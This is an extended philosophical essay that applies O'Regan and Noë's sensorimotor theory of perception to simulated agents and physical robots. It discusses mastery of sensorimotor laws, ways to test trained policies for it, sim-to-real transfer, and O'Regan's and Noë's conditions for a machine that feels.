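For an animal to see, O'Regan and Noë require that it explore its surroundings in a way governed by apparatus laws and object laws, and that it have mastered those laws, or be "tuned to" them. They do not require a living brain. A simulated rat explores under such laws as soon as it moves, even if it sends random commands. Showing that the rat has mastered them takes more evidence.

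### Missiles and goggles

O'Regan and Noë explain mastery using the example of a missile that follows an enemy plane by camera while zigzagging to avoid gunfire. When the missile turns left, the plane's image shifts right, and when the missile slows down, the image shrinks. The guidance system has to allow for both changes, or it would respond to the missile's own movements as if the plane had moved. A system that does this has mastered the laws of tracking planes.

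If a missile's guidance system breaks down, the camera may still work and send it images, but the system no longer uses them properly. The image still shifts right when the missile turns left, so the laws still hold, but the missile has lost its mastery of them.

Hutto (2005), in *Knowing what?*, asks why we shouldn't say that the broken missile has mastered different laws, the ones that describe how it now flies. A falling rock conforms to the law of gravity, but nobody thinks it is attuned to that law. To say that the missile is failing, we have to know what it is for. We know this about a device because someone designed it for a purpose.

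O'Regan and Noë can accept much of this, since their example of a missile turned into a fairground ride ties mastery to a system's purpose in its "habitual setting". Two identical guidance systems could differ in mastery because people use them differently. For a simulated agent, the reward defines the purpose, and the worlds it trained in are the habitual setting. The 2019 simulated rat could therefore make a mistake by mistiming its taps on the ball, whereas a falling rock can't make mistakes because it has no purpose.

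Hutto also objects that failure need not show a lack of knowledge. Lungs can fail, for example, but not because knowledge of how to breathe has been lost. Hutto would drop mastery from the theory at this level and keep only the claim that the structure of the senses determines the character of experience. But Hutto distinguishes ordinary breathing from the breath control that a deep-sea diver learns, and a trained policy is more like the diver. It succeeds because of practice, and may need more practice if someone changes the laws.

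O'Regan and Noë compare someone who has adapted to reversing goggles with someone who has just put them on. Any given movement changes the input of both wearers in the same way, so in the terms of Buhrmann and colleagues, they share a sensorimotor environment. O'Regan and Noë hold that the wearers' experience still differs, because only the adapted one has mastered the new laws. Their behavior also differs. If the goggles swap left and right, only the newcomer reaches to the wrong side for a cup.

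Adaptation can also be partial. In a commentary on the 2001 paper, the philosopher Justin Broackes recalls its example of a person wearing inverting spectacles. The world in general came to look the right way up to that person, but licence plates still looked reversed. An agent may likewise master some of its laws and not others, so a test has to specify which law it covers.

### The laptop and the ping-pong robot

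Block uses the example of a laptop that stores the few sensorimotor laws of a paralysed and nearly blind person to argue that such laws are not enough for experience. Block suggests putting half a ping-pong ball over each eye to get an idea of what that person sees. The experience is poor in detail but still vivid, and Block thinks the laptop obviously has nothing like it.

The example draws on a general objection to behaviourism. Block describes two computers that do the same sums, one in decimal and the other by converting to binary and back, with delays added so that their timing matches. Nobody could tell them apart by their answers, although they work differently. If experience depends on what happens between input and output, no test of behaviour will settle whether experience is present.

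O'Regan and Noë answer that they never identified experience with input-output relations, and they use the two goggle wearers to illustrate why. They deny that stored laws amount to know-how. They also point out that the nearly blind person has other senses, and so feels the heat of a glowing object as it comes closer as well as seeing the light grow. The laptop has nothing to connect with its light signal, and it also lacks thought and attention.

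A laptop that stores the laws hasn't mastered them, because the stored laws don't guide any movement. The problem can't simply be that someone put the laws there. Engineers routinely copy a trained network onto a second machine, and if the copy controls the same kind of body, it does what the original did without any practice.

O'Regan and Noë's doubt about "a machine without a body" rests on the same point, that know-how concerns movement, so it does not exclude the simulated rat. They add that the laptop would probably be conscious if it had understanding and a body that "functioned (to some degree) like ours", so their test is how the body works. Their reason doesn't support requiring a body of flesh or metal, though someone could still insist on one. It does limit what a simulated body can provide, since a rat whose skin is only cosmetic can't master the laws of feeling a texture through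 it.

Clark and Toribio also objected using the example of a robot that does have a body. It plays ping-pong using visual input, learns its own sensorimotor laws, and uses them to win. They thought this robot would meet every condition of the theory, but found it implausible that the robot had even a modest visual experience.

O'Regan and Noë agreed that the robot would not be conscious, because they thought it was too simple. It has no intentions, thoughts, concepts or language, and its mastery is crude compared with an animal's. They would grant at least primitive visual experience to a robot that used its mastery in a thoughtful and adaptable way. So they accept that the robot has some mastery, but deny that it has experience partly because it lacks cognitive access, which O'Regan treats as a separate condition.

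Recent results in robot table tennis count against the claim that the agent's mastery is crude. *Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan et al., 2024) reports that its robot won 13 of 29 matches, beating every beginner but none of the most advanced players. Sony AI's *What Happened After the Nature Paper* (2026) reports that the company's robot Ace, which trains in simulation, beat seven of the eight professionals it met between February and April 2026. They included Miyuu Kihara, ranked 26th in the world in women's singles. A single network of about 4.5 million weights controls Ace in every rally, combining three shot directions with three kinds of spin.

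The other half of the reply still applies to Ace. Miu Hirano, an Olympic silver medallist who lost to it, said that a human opponent who falls behind gets discouraged and can be put under pressure, but the robot "just resets" after a mistake. Ace is therefore good evidence that an agent can have excellent mastery without much of a mental life.

### Asking for an untried movement

A policy could succeed by mastering the laws or by repeating movements that happened to work. One way to tell which is to test whether the agent can predict what it would sense after a movement it has never made. If a simulated rat has only walked round a box to the left, for example, a researcher can save the state, have the agent predict the view from the right, and then move the rat there and compare the prediction with what the renderer draws.

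Testing for mastery of the laws requires an agent that makes predictions. Alexander Maye and Andreas Engel have built robots that predict by recording how often each sensory observation has followed each action and turning the counts into probabilities. If rolling forward has led to a bump nine times out of ten in a given situation, the robot predicts a bump there with a probability of 0.9. By predicting several steps ahead, one robot could plan even when its actions took effect only after a delay. It learned to save energy and avoid familiar obstacles.

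In *The Sensorimotor Account of Sensory Consciousness* (2016), Maye and Engel discuss whether such a robot could be conscious in any form. They propose that consciousness starts when an agent, of its own accord, uses its knowledge of sensorimotor laws to make predictions and organises its actions around those predictions. The agent would not need thoughts about its own thoughts. This requirement is weaker than the one O'Regan and Noë applied when they objected that the ping-pong robot had no concepts or language.

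The robots are a good case of mastery because they learn the laws by acting and then act on them. Block's laptop does neither. But avoiding a known obstacle doesn't test the robots on an untried movement, and a table of counts can't be used to predict the result of an action the robot has never taken in a similar situation. To predict the unseen side of a box, a robot would need to have learned something more general.

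Most policies output only commands, so the researcher has to test their behavior, for instance by putting the reward behind the box and blocking the way round on the left. If the rat goes round to the right without further training, it has learned more than which actions worked before.

A wrong prediction is weaker evidence, because on O'Regan and Degenaar's account of seeing red, an agent might predict badly and still have mastery. An agent may also lack mastery even though one part of it predicts perfectly, if the part that chooses its actions doesn't use the predictions, much as the broken missile receives images but doesn't use them.

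### Changing one law at a time

A researcher can also put a simulated agent in the position of the person with new goggles. Suppose someone turns the rat's camera 10 degrees to the right without turning its head. A ball straight ahead now appears to the left, so a rat that relies on the old apparatus law will tap too far left, missing by about 3.5 centimetres if the ball is 20 centimetres away. A rat that runs to the ball and keeps correcting its course will still arrive, but along a curve.

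Other changes should cause different mistakes. If the researcher halves gravity, a jump with the same take-off will carry the rat twice as far. If the camera image arrives 50 milliseconds late, the rat will tap 5 centimetres behind a ball that rolls past at a metre per second.

The direction and size of the rat's mistake are more informative than the failure itself. A network may do badly with any unfamiliar image, so the researcher should also try a change that leaves the sensorimotor laws alone, such as repainting the walls. If the rat does as badly with new paint as with the turned camera, the test shows that the network is fragile, but not whether it uses the law. If the rat copes with new paint but taps 3.5 centimetres to the left when the camera turns, it was using the law that connects the camera's direction with the ball's.

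Relearning provides further evidence. After more training with the turned camera, the rat should hit the ball again, and when the researcher turns the camera back, it should miss to the right. If the rat adapts much faster than an untrained network learns the task, it has probably kept the laws that the change left intact, such as how the image expands as the rat approaches.

However, it matters which part of the system does the relearning. In many systems, a separate training program adjusts the network's weights, and engineers switch it off when training ends. A policy that recovers within a few steps while its weights are frozen can adapt by itself, but if it recovers only when engineers restart the training program, the capacity to adapt belongs to the larger system that includes that program. O'Regan and Noë did not have to make this distinction, because people who put on goggles do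 their own relearning.

### Looking inside the network

Block's example of the two computers suggests looking at the network itself. Researchers can train a small additional program, called a probe, to read some quantity from the network's internal activity. For the policy that brakes 2 seconds before it would reach a sphere, a probe might recover the time remaining before contact.

But the activity may encode the time without affecting the brakes. The researcher can test this by changing the activity so that it encodes 1 second instead of 5 and seeing whether the policy brakes. If it does, the network was using the time, as the working missile does and the broken one does not.

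If a probe finds nothing, that is only weak evidence that the network hasn't mastered the law. The network may store the information in a form the probe can't read, or may have mastered the law without storing a description of it.

### How a memorised routine can pass

If the gaps in the rat's corridor were always in the same places, a policy could learn to run for forty steps, jump, run for thirty more and jump again. It would score as well as a policy that used the image to find the gaps, and turning its camera would not affect it. So an agent that performs just as well after its camera is turned has not necessarily passed the test. The researcher would have to move a gap, or freeze the image halfway along the corridor, to find out whether the agent was using the image.

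*AffordSim* (2026) reports a result that looks like partial memorisation. Robots trained only in simulation had to pick up a banana and put it on a plate in real tests, where the objects could lie anywhere within a 10-centimetre window. A robot-control model called Pi 0.5 succeeded in 1 of 10 attempts after training with the objects always in the same position, and in 3 of 10 after training on the same number of demonstrations spread over a 10-centimetre range. It succeeded in 5 with a 20-centimetre range and 4 with a 30-centimetre range, but it also trained on more demonstrations for these wider ranges. With ten attempts per setting, a difference of one isn't meaningful, but the pattern is what one would expect if the first version had mostly learned a single reach.

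Even in the physical world, an agent can succeed by following a fixed routine. A search program finds the motions for Ace's serves in simulation before the match. The program originally simulated the same toss every time, and many of the serves it found failed on the real robot. Sony AI then had it test each serve with a range of tosses and keep only the serves that worked for all of them. Far fewer of these failed, but a swing that works for every toss in the range need not respond to the toss. Ace's rallies are better evidence of mastery because the network has to respond to whatever shot the opponent plays.

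### From the simulator to a physical robot

Running a policy trained in a simulator on a physical robot, called transfer, changes many laws at once. The motors lag, the floor gives differently, and a real camera replaces the renderer. If the policy still works, it can't have depended on errors peculiar to the simulator, such as a floor where things slide more easily in one direction.

Some policies trained in simulation now work almost as well in the real world as policies trained there. *Zero-HLM* (2026) tested a humanoid robot on tasks that combine walking with handling objects. After fine-tuning on 100 simulated demonstrations, its control model completed 43.3% of real-world attempts, compared with 46.7% after fine-tuning on 100 real demonstrations. When the experimenters changed the robot's starting position and the layout, a version fine-tuned on 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded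 69% of the time, compared with 23% for the version fine-tuned on 100 real ones. The simulated demonstrations probably helped more because there were more of them and they covered more situations. The model had also been trained before fine-tuning, so it did not learn everything from the simulator.

*Zero-HLM* also made the comparison in the simulator, where the model fine-tuned on real demonstrations succeeded in 31 of 100 attempts and the one fine-tuned on simulated demonstrations in 39. A policy that had practised under either set of laws could therefore cope to some extent with the other.

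Differences in appearance between simulation and reality can by themselves lower a policy's success rate. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (He and Xu, 2026) describes SplatSim, a 2025 system by Qureshi and colleagues that replaces the simulator's renderer with reconstructions of real scenes. Policies trained in SplatSim succeeded in 86.25% of real-world attempts, compared with 97.5% for policies trained on real data.

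He and Xu warn that a headline success rate doesn't show where an improvement came from. They graded one claim about transfer from each of 185 papers. In 145, the comparison isolated what the researchers had transferred, but only 15 of these also reported how much the results varied. He and Xu found no independent replications. The success rates are good evidence that transfer happens, but we can't infer much from them about what the policy has learned.

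A failed transfer is also ambiguous, because a policy that falls over on a real floor may still have mastered the laws it trained under, as the ANYmal policies that fell under ordinary physics may have.

### Training across varied physics

Many policies transfer because engineers train them under many different sets of laws. In this method, called domain randomisation, the simulator draws new physical values at random during training, often before each practice run. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) delayed a robot's commands by 0, 5, 10, 15 or 20 milliseconds and added random errors of about two degrees to its joint readings. *Imagine2Real* (2026) had a humanoid handle an object whose mass varied from 0.05 to 1.5 kilograms, and pushed the robot every few seconds with a force of up to 20 newtons.

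According to He and Xu, varying the simulated physics was not enough when Tan and colleagues tried it on a four-legged robot in 2018. Tan's team first had to build a better model of the motors and then vary only what remained uncertain. Ace's engineers likewise used data from real matches to correct their models of how the ball flies and bounces.

When a network transfers successfully from a simulator to a physical robot, nothing in it changes, including its weights. So if the robot has mastered its laws, it seems that the simulated agent must already have had the same mastery.

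O'Regan and Noë allow the same guidance system to count differently in different settings, as with the fairground ride, so the inference is not automatic. But the robot's purpose is the same in simulation and in the real world, and if its training covered a range of physical parameters that includes the real values, the real world arguably falls within its habitual setting.

A more serious reply is that the policy may have learned to tolerate both sets of laws without mastering either. He and Xu describe the purpose of randomisation as training a model so that it "tolerates the variation". *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which is about balancing a pole on a moving cart, similarly says that the method makes a policy less sensitive to the physical values.

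Suppose a robot uses two fingers with a friction coefficient of 0.5 to lift objects across the range of masses in *Imagine2Real*. To hold a mass m, each finger must press with a force of at least mg/(2 × 0.5), or mg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. That is about 0.5 newtons for the lightest object and 14.7 for the heaviest. A policy that always presses with 15 newtons will never drop any of them, in the simulator or outside it, without needing to detect their weight.

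*Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports that varying the camera's position and the height of the table improved transfer more than varying the lighting or background did. Changing some of the variations at every frame, instead of once per practice run, helped further, raising real-world success by roughly 3 to 8% for the camera's position and the background. When the camera jumps between frames, no exact law connects the robot's movements with the shifts in its image, so the policy can learn only the rougher relations that hold despite the jumps.

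A defender of the theory can answer that mastery involves ignoring some differences. O'Regan and Degenaar say that someone who adapts to a sensorimotor invariant becomes "relatively insensitive to the variations". For example, a person who sees a tomato as red in both white and blue light has learned to disregard a large change in the light that reaches the eye. By the same reasoning, the robot that always squeezes hard has mastered a law that holds in both worlds, namely that a firm grip keeps things from falling.

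This answer is fair for grip but not for weight. People who see red in any light can usually tell that the light has changed, whereas the robot treats a feather and a hammer alike. On the sensorimotor theory, the robot might feel that it is holding something but could not feel how heavy the object is. The argument from the unchanged network therefore establishes a single mastery only of the laws that the policy uses in both places.

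Some policies adapt to the differences. He and Xu describe a 2021 method by Kumar and colleagues in which part of the network estimates the current physical conditions from the robot's recent movements and their results. A four-legged robot using this method adjusted to new conditions within a fraction of a second. In 2024, Radosavovic and colleagues had a humanoid robot walk outdoors using a network trained only in varied simulations. The robot handled disturbances without any change to the network's weights.

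Such a policy resembles a missile imagined by O'Regan and Noë, which stores programs for several kinds of plane and uses only the one for the plane it is following. The policy has learned to distinguish kinds of floor, and the simulated floor and the real floor are two of them. A researcher can check this by replacing a light load with a heavy one in mid-stride, or by erasing the policy's record of its recent movements. A policy that identifies which floor it is on should then falter until it has taken a few more steps, while one that merely tolerates many floors would walk on as before.

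## O'Regan's conditions for a robot that feels

A robot that adjusts to a new floor within a fraction of a second passes a demanding test of mastery, but O'Regan and Noë never thought that mastery was enough for experience. In their 2001 reply to critics, they describe a robot that would have experience. It has mastered its sensorimotor laws, and it uses the fact that it is exercising this mastery when it plans and acts. Its encounters with things also have bodiliness, meaning that moving its body immediately changes its sensory input, and grabbiness, meaning that sudden changes in the input seize its attention. They write that there would be "something it is like" for this robot to perceive, using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, and that "the robot would agree!"

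In 2005, O'Regan and colleagues discussed bodiliness and grabbiness, which they called "corporality" and "alerting capacity", and treated both as measurable. Arrabales and O'Regan (2010), in *How to Make a Robot that Feels*, add that a robot that feels needs a notion of self, and that this self must have cognitive access to what the robot is doing. O'Regan's 2011 book, *Why Red Doesn't Sound Like a Bell*, moved from vision to feeling in general. In *What would the robots play?* (2011), he told Duch, Nowakowski and Wachowski that the 2001 paper had overemphasised action, and that his later work on sensory presence and cognitive access sets him apart from Noë.

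### Why the book on the table seems present

O'Regan and Noë explain bodiliness and grabbiness by comparing two books. Suppose someone is looking at a book on a table and knows there is another on a desk in the next room. Blinking, turning their head or casting a shadow changes how the first book affects their senses but makes no difference to the second. If a mouse moves the first book, their eyes flick to it, whereas the second could fall off the desk without their noticing. O'Regan and Noë think these two properties distinguish seeing a thing from merely knowing about it.

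In the mouse example, the world changed the person's input, and the change seized their attention. O'Regan later treated changes in input caused by the world as a separate property, insubordinateness. He explained why it matters in *Kevin O'Regan on consciousness and qualia*, an interview with Paul Verschure for the Convergent Science Network podcast. Our sense of limb position changes whenever we move, so it has plenty of bodiliness, but the outside world hardly ever changes it. O'Regan thinks this is one reason we don't feel the position of an arm the way we feel a touch. Blood sugar lacks grabbiness, because it can change dramatically without interrupting a person's thoughts, although the person may faint.

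*How voluntary control over information and body movements determines "what it's like"* (O'Regan, 2023) adds interruptibility, which means that something can come between a source and a sense organ and cut off the signal. An experience seems to come from outside when it has bodiliness, insubordinateness and interruptibility. An afterimage moves with the eye and nothing can block it, so it seems internal. Music from headphones doesn't change when the listener turns their head, so it seems to be inside the head. If O'Regan is right, headphones that adjusted the sound to each turn of the head should make the music seem to come from outside.

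According to O'Regan, an agent's feeling of contact with the world consists in its readiness to notice that its interaction has these properties. He insists that the properties do not produce the feeling.

### Supplying the properties in a simulator

A physics engine and a renderer can easily provide bodiliness. Suppose the simulated rat's camera has a 90-degree field of view across 64 pixels, which gives it a focal length of 32 pixels. If the rat turns its head 10 degrees, the image of an object straight ahead moves by 32 × tan 10°, or about 6 pixels. If the camera were fixed to the maze wall instead, turning the head would not change the view of the maze.

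Policies often receive other kinds of input as well as images, or instead of them, and these can lack some of the properties.

| Input | Does moving the body change it at once? | Can the world change it? | Can something block it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image from a camera on the head | Yes | Yes, if something else moves | Yes |
| A ball's coordinates, measured from a corner of the room | Only if the agent moves the ball | Yes, if the ball rolls | No |
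| Angles of the agent's own joints | Yes | Only if something pushes a limb | No |
| Random noise | No | Yes, in the sense that it changes by itself | No |

By O'Regan's criteria, an agent that receives the ball's coordinates would know about the ball without seeing it. The agent is like someone whose friend keeps phoning to say where the book in the next room is. The information may be perfect, but it doesn't change when the agent turns away or when a wall blocks the view.

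An agent that sensed only noise would be in the same position as a person in sensory deprivation, even though noise seems to meet the definition of insubordinateness because it changes without the agent's doing. O'Regan told Duch and colleagues that people hallucinate during sensory deprivation because their actions no longer affect their input, so they can't distinguish changes in the world from random activity in the brain. When a ball rolls past, however, the agent can turn its head and find that the ball's image shifts as it should.

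A simulator could also fake bodiliness by playing back the images from an earlier run. A rat that repeated exactly the same commands would receive the right images, but if it turned its head another way, the recording would continue unchanged. O'Regan and Noë define bodiliness and grabbiness "strictly in functional terms", so a mechanism that gave the right result for every movement would produce real bodiliness, even if a programmer had written it.

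As with the still hand on the bottle, the agent need not be moving at the time. O'Regan told Arrabales that even patients in a vegetative state could have sensory experience if they had moved in the past and assumed, perhaps wrongly, that moving would still change their input in the same way. A simulated agent whose motors were disconnected after training could therefore still qualify. O'Regan told Verschure that an agent that had never moved, in a world that never changed, could not develop our notion of colour and would take a red surface under blue light to be blue.

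O'Regan uses "grabbiness" to mean that the senses can take over an agent's cognitive processing. A physics engine cannot supply this. It can produce a sudden flash, but the agent's policy determines whether the flash interrupts anything. A simple policy that turns each image directly into a command responds to the flash as it does to any other image, and has no ongoing cognitive processing to interrupt. A programmer could add a rule that turns the agent's head towards any flash, but this would imitate only the outward sign of grabbiness.

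To test for it, a researcher could suddenly move a ball while the agent was planning a route. If the plan came late or went wrong, the ball had probably taken resources that the planning needed. The same movement spread over several seconds should disrupt the plan less. If the agent is like people, a sudden movement that coincides with a brief blank in the image should also disrupt it less. Viewers miss large changes to a scene under such conditions, an effect called change blindness that O'Regan helped to discover.

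An engineer might run vision and planning on separate processors so that neither delays the other. The agent might then plan better, but on O'Regan's account it would lose part of what makes perception feel present.

### The dishwashing robot

The guided missile already has bodiliness and insubordinateness, and engineers could add an alarm that interrupts its tracking when a second plane appears. Yet O'Regan holds that missiles, thermostats, plants and the digestive system feel nothing. They all interact with their surroundings according to sensorimotor laws, so they would all feel if such interaction were enough for feeling.

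O'Regan concludes that feeling requires cognitive access. He considers whether learning, flexibility or complexity might be what a frog or a mouse has and a thermostat lacks, but rejects them because economies and evolution have these too and presumably feel nothing. He also rejects an explanation based on brain systems for emotion or arousal, since we could still ask why activity in those systems feels like anything. He explains cognitive access with the example of washing dishes.

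Someone absorbed in a television programme can still wash the dishes well. They wipe the plate with the sponge rather than the sponge with the plate, so they are making use of the sponge's softness, but we wouldn't normally say they were conscious of it. A robot could do the same by detecting that sponges are soft and dishes are hard. Displaying a message that it was checking for softness would make no difference, because the robot's dishwashing program could produce the message automatically.

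To be conscious of the softness, the robot would have to know what it was doing in a wider context. It would have to be able to turn its attention to the heat of the water, the sound of the television or the tiredness in its limbs. It might also consider that there are more dishes than usual today, or that reading a book would be more pleasant. O'Regan calls these facts "latent" because the robot is not using them but could at any moment. He calls using the softness while these other facts remain available "higher order cognitive access".

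O'Regan distinguishes this from learning that a sponge is soft by reading about it, because the latent facts include facts about the contact itself. The robot could notice that it is using its right hand and that moving its fingers changes what they sense. It could also notice that an insect in the sponge might brush against them, or that a hidden pin would seize its attention. Reading about a sponge gives no access to facts like these. The robot must have cognitive access to bodiliness, insubordinateness and grabbiness, so these properties can't replace that access.

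O'Regan has sometimes set a lower standard. In the Convergent Science Network interview, Verschure described a humanoid robot that squeezes objects and uses sensors in its fingertips to classify them as hard or soft. O'Regan said it would also need grabbiness, so that a needle in its finger would divert its cognitive resources. When Verschure offered to add "some sort of exception detector", O'Regan agreed that the robot would have feel. Yet this robot has no thoughts about its tiredness or about books, and seems no more conscious than the dishwashing robot.

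Anyone applying O'Regan's conditions to a simulated agent has to choose between these standards. The 2014 standard is better, because his argument about thermostats depends on it. It would be easy to give a thermostat a classifier and an alarm.

### Whether feeling needs cognitive access

Hutto and Erik Myin, one of O'Regan's co-authors in 2005, would drop the requirement of cognitive access and explain consciousness by sensorimotor contingencies alone. According to O'Regan, they object that requiring cognitive access concedes that experience depends on intellect and internal representations. O'Regan acknowledges the intuitions that might motivate their view. A person who chats while washing up still seems to feel the sponge in some sense, and newborn babies and frogs seem to feel things without much thought.

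O'Regan doesn't object to describing cognitive access without representations, or to treating it as a matter of degree. But he thinks the theory needs something that plays the role of cognitive access, because otherwise thermostats would feel. This argument shows that interaction alone isn't enough for feeling, but not that feeling requires as much as the conscious dishwasher has. *The Sensorimotor Account of Sensory Consciousness* sets a weaker requirement, that an agent act on its own predictions. This would exclude an ordinary thermostat, though a frog might meet it.

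O'Regan defends the stricter standard as what people normally mean by being conscious of something. He accepts the "uncomfortable" consequence that babies and animals do not consciously experience pain as human adults do, "if at all". He therefore thinks we need other grounds for decisions about animal rights and anaesthetics for babies. Many people would take that consequence as evidence that the definition is wrong, since they say that babies are in pain without first asking what else a baby could be thinking about.

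O'Regan also reports the opposite complaint from Block, who thinks cognitive access does not narrow the gap between physical processes and experience, and covertly brings in the idea of consciousness. O'Regan denies this, because access only means using facts in decisions, plans and speech. Arrabales and O'Regan similarly argue that ordinary computation can achieve both access and a notion of self, so neither is part of the hard problem of explaining why anything feels like something.

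O'Regan's wording makes Block's suspicion understandable. The 2014 chapter concludes that phenomenal consciousness is nothing more than "potential conscious access to all these facts", which is circular because it uses "conscious" to explain consciousness. We can remove the circularity by reading "conscious access" as readiness to use the facts in planning and speech. But Block could still ask why being ready to use a fact should feel like anything.

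O'Regan answers that nothing remains to explain once we have said what people mean by feeling. When Verschure remarked that this risked making the theory true by definition, O'Regan said, "That's right", and compared it to the definition of life. Biologists stopped looking for a vital spirit and began to explain how organisms reproduce and metabolise. Whether a virus is alive became a matter of where to draw the line. The comparison will persuade only people who already think that feeling, like life, is a set of abilities. Others could still ask whether a robot that met every condition feels anything.

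### Pain, hunger and fear

Paine (2014), in *Heideggerian Credentials?*, draws on the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of traditional artificial intelligence and objects that emotion is missing from O'Regan's robot and its sense of self. Such a robot could register that a pin had entered its finger, and that its attention had shifted there, without minding.

O'Regan told Verschure that he had not thought much about emotions. He suggested that nothing in the brain generates fear, and that fear consists in such things as being ready to run and having a faster heartbeat. In 2023, he gave a more detailed account, in which being angry with someone involves going over what they did and noting that one feels aggressive towards them and that one's jaw is set. He also argued that a shortage of nutrients changes what a person is motivated to do, and that feeling hungry consists in noting those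 changes. He counts aversion and changes in motivation as essential to pain, too.

This gives emotions a place in the theory, but it also makes pain harder for a robot to feel than softness. O'Regan told Verschure that the robot in the *Terminator* films would feel pain in a vat of boiling oil. On the 2023 account, it would need both an exception detector and an aversion to what was happening. O'Regan still does not fully answer Paine, because he describes emotions as further experiences a robot might have and does not show that a self could exist without them.

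Most simulated bodies have little that could serve as the bodily side of an emotion. The 2019 simulated rat collects blue orbs because its training rewarded this, but it does not grow weaker if it misses them. A programmer could give it an energy store that drains as it moves, refills when it reaches an orb, and slows its legs when low. The rat would then have a deficit that it could correct by collecting orbs. But on O'Regan's account, it would not feel hungry unless it could also notice how the deficit was changing its motivation.

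### The charge of chauvinism

O'Regan thinks people resist the idea of machines that feel mainly out of fear. In the 2014 chapter, he recalls that many people in the early twentieth century felt threatened by the idea that life might be a chemical process. He thinks people now feel threatened by the idea that feeling is a way of interacting with the world, since machines can interact with it too. He calls this resistance "anthropocentric chauvinism" and suggests that people unconsciously keep the concept of consciousness vague to protect it from machines. He told Verschure that it would be "sort of racist" to deny feeling to an agent with bodiliness, insubordinateness and grabbiness. In the abstract of a 2021 talk, *Why machines will soon have phenomenal consciousness*, he predicts conscious machines "in the next decades". In *How to make a machine that is conscious and really feels*, he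 sees "no obstacle" to them.

The charge may be true of some people, but it is about their motives and doesn't address their arguments. Even if Seth would like humans to be special, that wouldn't weaken his point that some functions need particular materials.

A version of the charge also applies to O'Regan. He bases his standard for consciousness on how adults talk about their own attention. By that standard, newborn babies and frogs have less feeling than many defenders of biological consciousness would grant them, and a sophisticated robot qualifies as conscious more easily than a simple animal does.

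### From robots to simulated bodies

O'Regan's examples are physical robots. He does not discuss agents with simulated bodies in either interview, in the published account of the 2010 talk or in the 2014 chapter. The closest he comes is telling Duch and colleagues that nothing special has to go into "robots or artificial agents" to make them conscious. He expects people to call artificial agents conscious once they can think about their own states, interact with their environments and have social interactions. He doesn't say whether the environment could be simulated.

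O'Regan told Verschure that softness is like a mathematical equivalence class, a set of cases that count as the same for some purpose. It doesn't matter which fingers press the sponge, or whether they belong to a person, another animal or a robot with a mechanical gripper, as long as the sponge yields. We can infer that this description also fits a simulated finger that sinks a centimetre into a simulated sponge but only a millimetre into a harder one. O'Regan adds that softness would probably feel different to someone with different muscles. It might also feel different to a simulated hand, but it would still be softness.

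The remaining conditions raise no new difficulty. A simulator can supply bodiliness, insubordinateness and interruptibility, while grabbiness, cognitive access and a notion of self depend on the agent's program. If computation can provide the last three for a robot, as O'Regan believes, it can provide them for an agent whose body is simulated, since the same program could control either body. O'Regan also says that every feeling must have an objective description in terms of behaviour that others can observe. Researchers can watch a simulated hand on a screen and read the exact forces from the simulator.

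The weakest step is the assumption that a simulated movement counts as a movement. When Verschure asked whether shifting one's attention around a scene could take the place of moving one's eyes, O'Regan replied, "I don't want to use virtual movements at all", because sensory perception "involves real motion". He was rejecting movements that happen only in the mind, although out of context his words seem to exclude every simulated body.

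He added that really squeezing a sponge immediately changes the input from the fingertips, while only thinking about squeezing it does not. By this test, the simulated rat really moves when it turns its head, because the turn changes the image that reaches its policy. O'Regan could still reply, like a defender of the storm objection, that real motion must happen in physical space. In that case, no simulated agent could meet his first condition, however well it planned or knew what it was doing.

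## Noë's demand for skillful engagement with a world

Noë's later writing on machines discusses quiz programs, language models and computers in general, so applying his views to simulated bodies means starting from what he requires of any perceiver. In 2004 he required bodily skill. He later added that the skill must give access to a world that contains more than the perceiver has taken in, and that the perceiver must be a living thing with something at stake. His most recent work also stresses practices, such as language and music, that people both take part in and resist.

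A simulated agent could fail to meet Noë's demand because its world is simulated or because people built it. The second reason would also apply to a metal robot.

### Bodily skill

Noë's model of a perceiver in *Action in Perception* (2004) is a blind person tapping their way around a cluttered room. In his précis of the book, Noë argues that only a creature with bodily skills could perceive. He imagines someone who is deaf and blind and can't move because they have lost all sense of where their limbs are, but who still has feeling in their skin. He suggests that if a warm spoon touched this person's thigh, they would feel warmth somewhere but would not perceive a warm thing against their leg.

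He also cites a 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein, who harnessed two kittens to a carousel. One kitten walked, which turned the carousel and carried the other through the air, so both had the same views. Only the kitten that walked developed normal depth perception.

The simulated rat resembles the walking kitten, because its own commands change what it sees. A network trained only on video from another agent's camera is more like the kitten that was carried. Clark and Toribio's ping-pong robot also has bodily skill. Noë discussed it again in *Understanding action in perception* (2007), a reply to his critics Ryan Hickerson and Fred Keijzer. He describes perceiving as something "the animal as a whole" does, but his examples depend on whether the perceiver can move itself, not on whether it is alive.

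### A world beyond the glance

Noë, in *Concept Pluralism, Direct Perception, and the Fragility of Presence* (2015), asks how we can experience whole objects when we never see all of a solid thing at once. He answers that the hidden parts are present to us because we know how to bring them into view. "Presence is availability," he writes. He calls this presence fragile because things get in the way, and perceivers must constantly peer, squint or move to keep what they are looking at in view. He compares seeing to fielding in baseball, which happens across the whole field and not inside the player's head.

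A box in the simulated maze has a far side that the renderer will draw when the rat walks round it. Whether that side is available to the rat beforehand depends on the rat's policy. A researcher could test this by dropping a panel between the rat and a ball it is following. If the rat steps sideways to get the ball back in view, it has some of the skill that Noë describes. If it behaves as though the ball no longer existed, it lacks that skill, and so would a physical robot with the same policy.

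It might still matter that the box is simulated. Noë's discussion of the brain in a vat bears on this, although he aims it at neuroscientists who think the brain produces consciousness by itself. In *Out of our heads* (2009), he calls the idea of a conscious brain in a vat absurd. The vat would have to nourish the cells, remove their waste and control their stimulation as a body does, so it would in effect be a living body. He takes the point from Evan Thompson and Diego Cosmelli, who conclude in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World?* (2012) that any working vat would be a substitute body, and the brain inside it part of "an embodied agent in the world". Noë adds that the vat might also need "a reasonable facsimile of the environment".

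Noë had gone further in a 2008 talk, *Life Is the Way the Animal Is in the World*. Asked whether we would have the experiences we have now if a scientist fed our brains the right stimulation, he answers "Yes, of course", because the scientist would have set up a new kind of coupling between brain, body and world. The experiment would still include a world, so it could not show that the brain alone is enough for experience. Noë suggests that the result would be "consciousness in a world in a vat".

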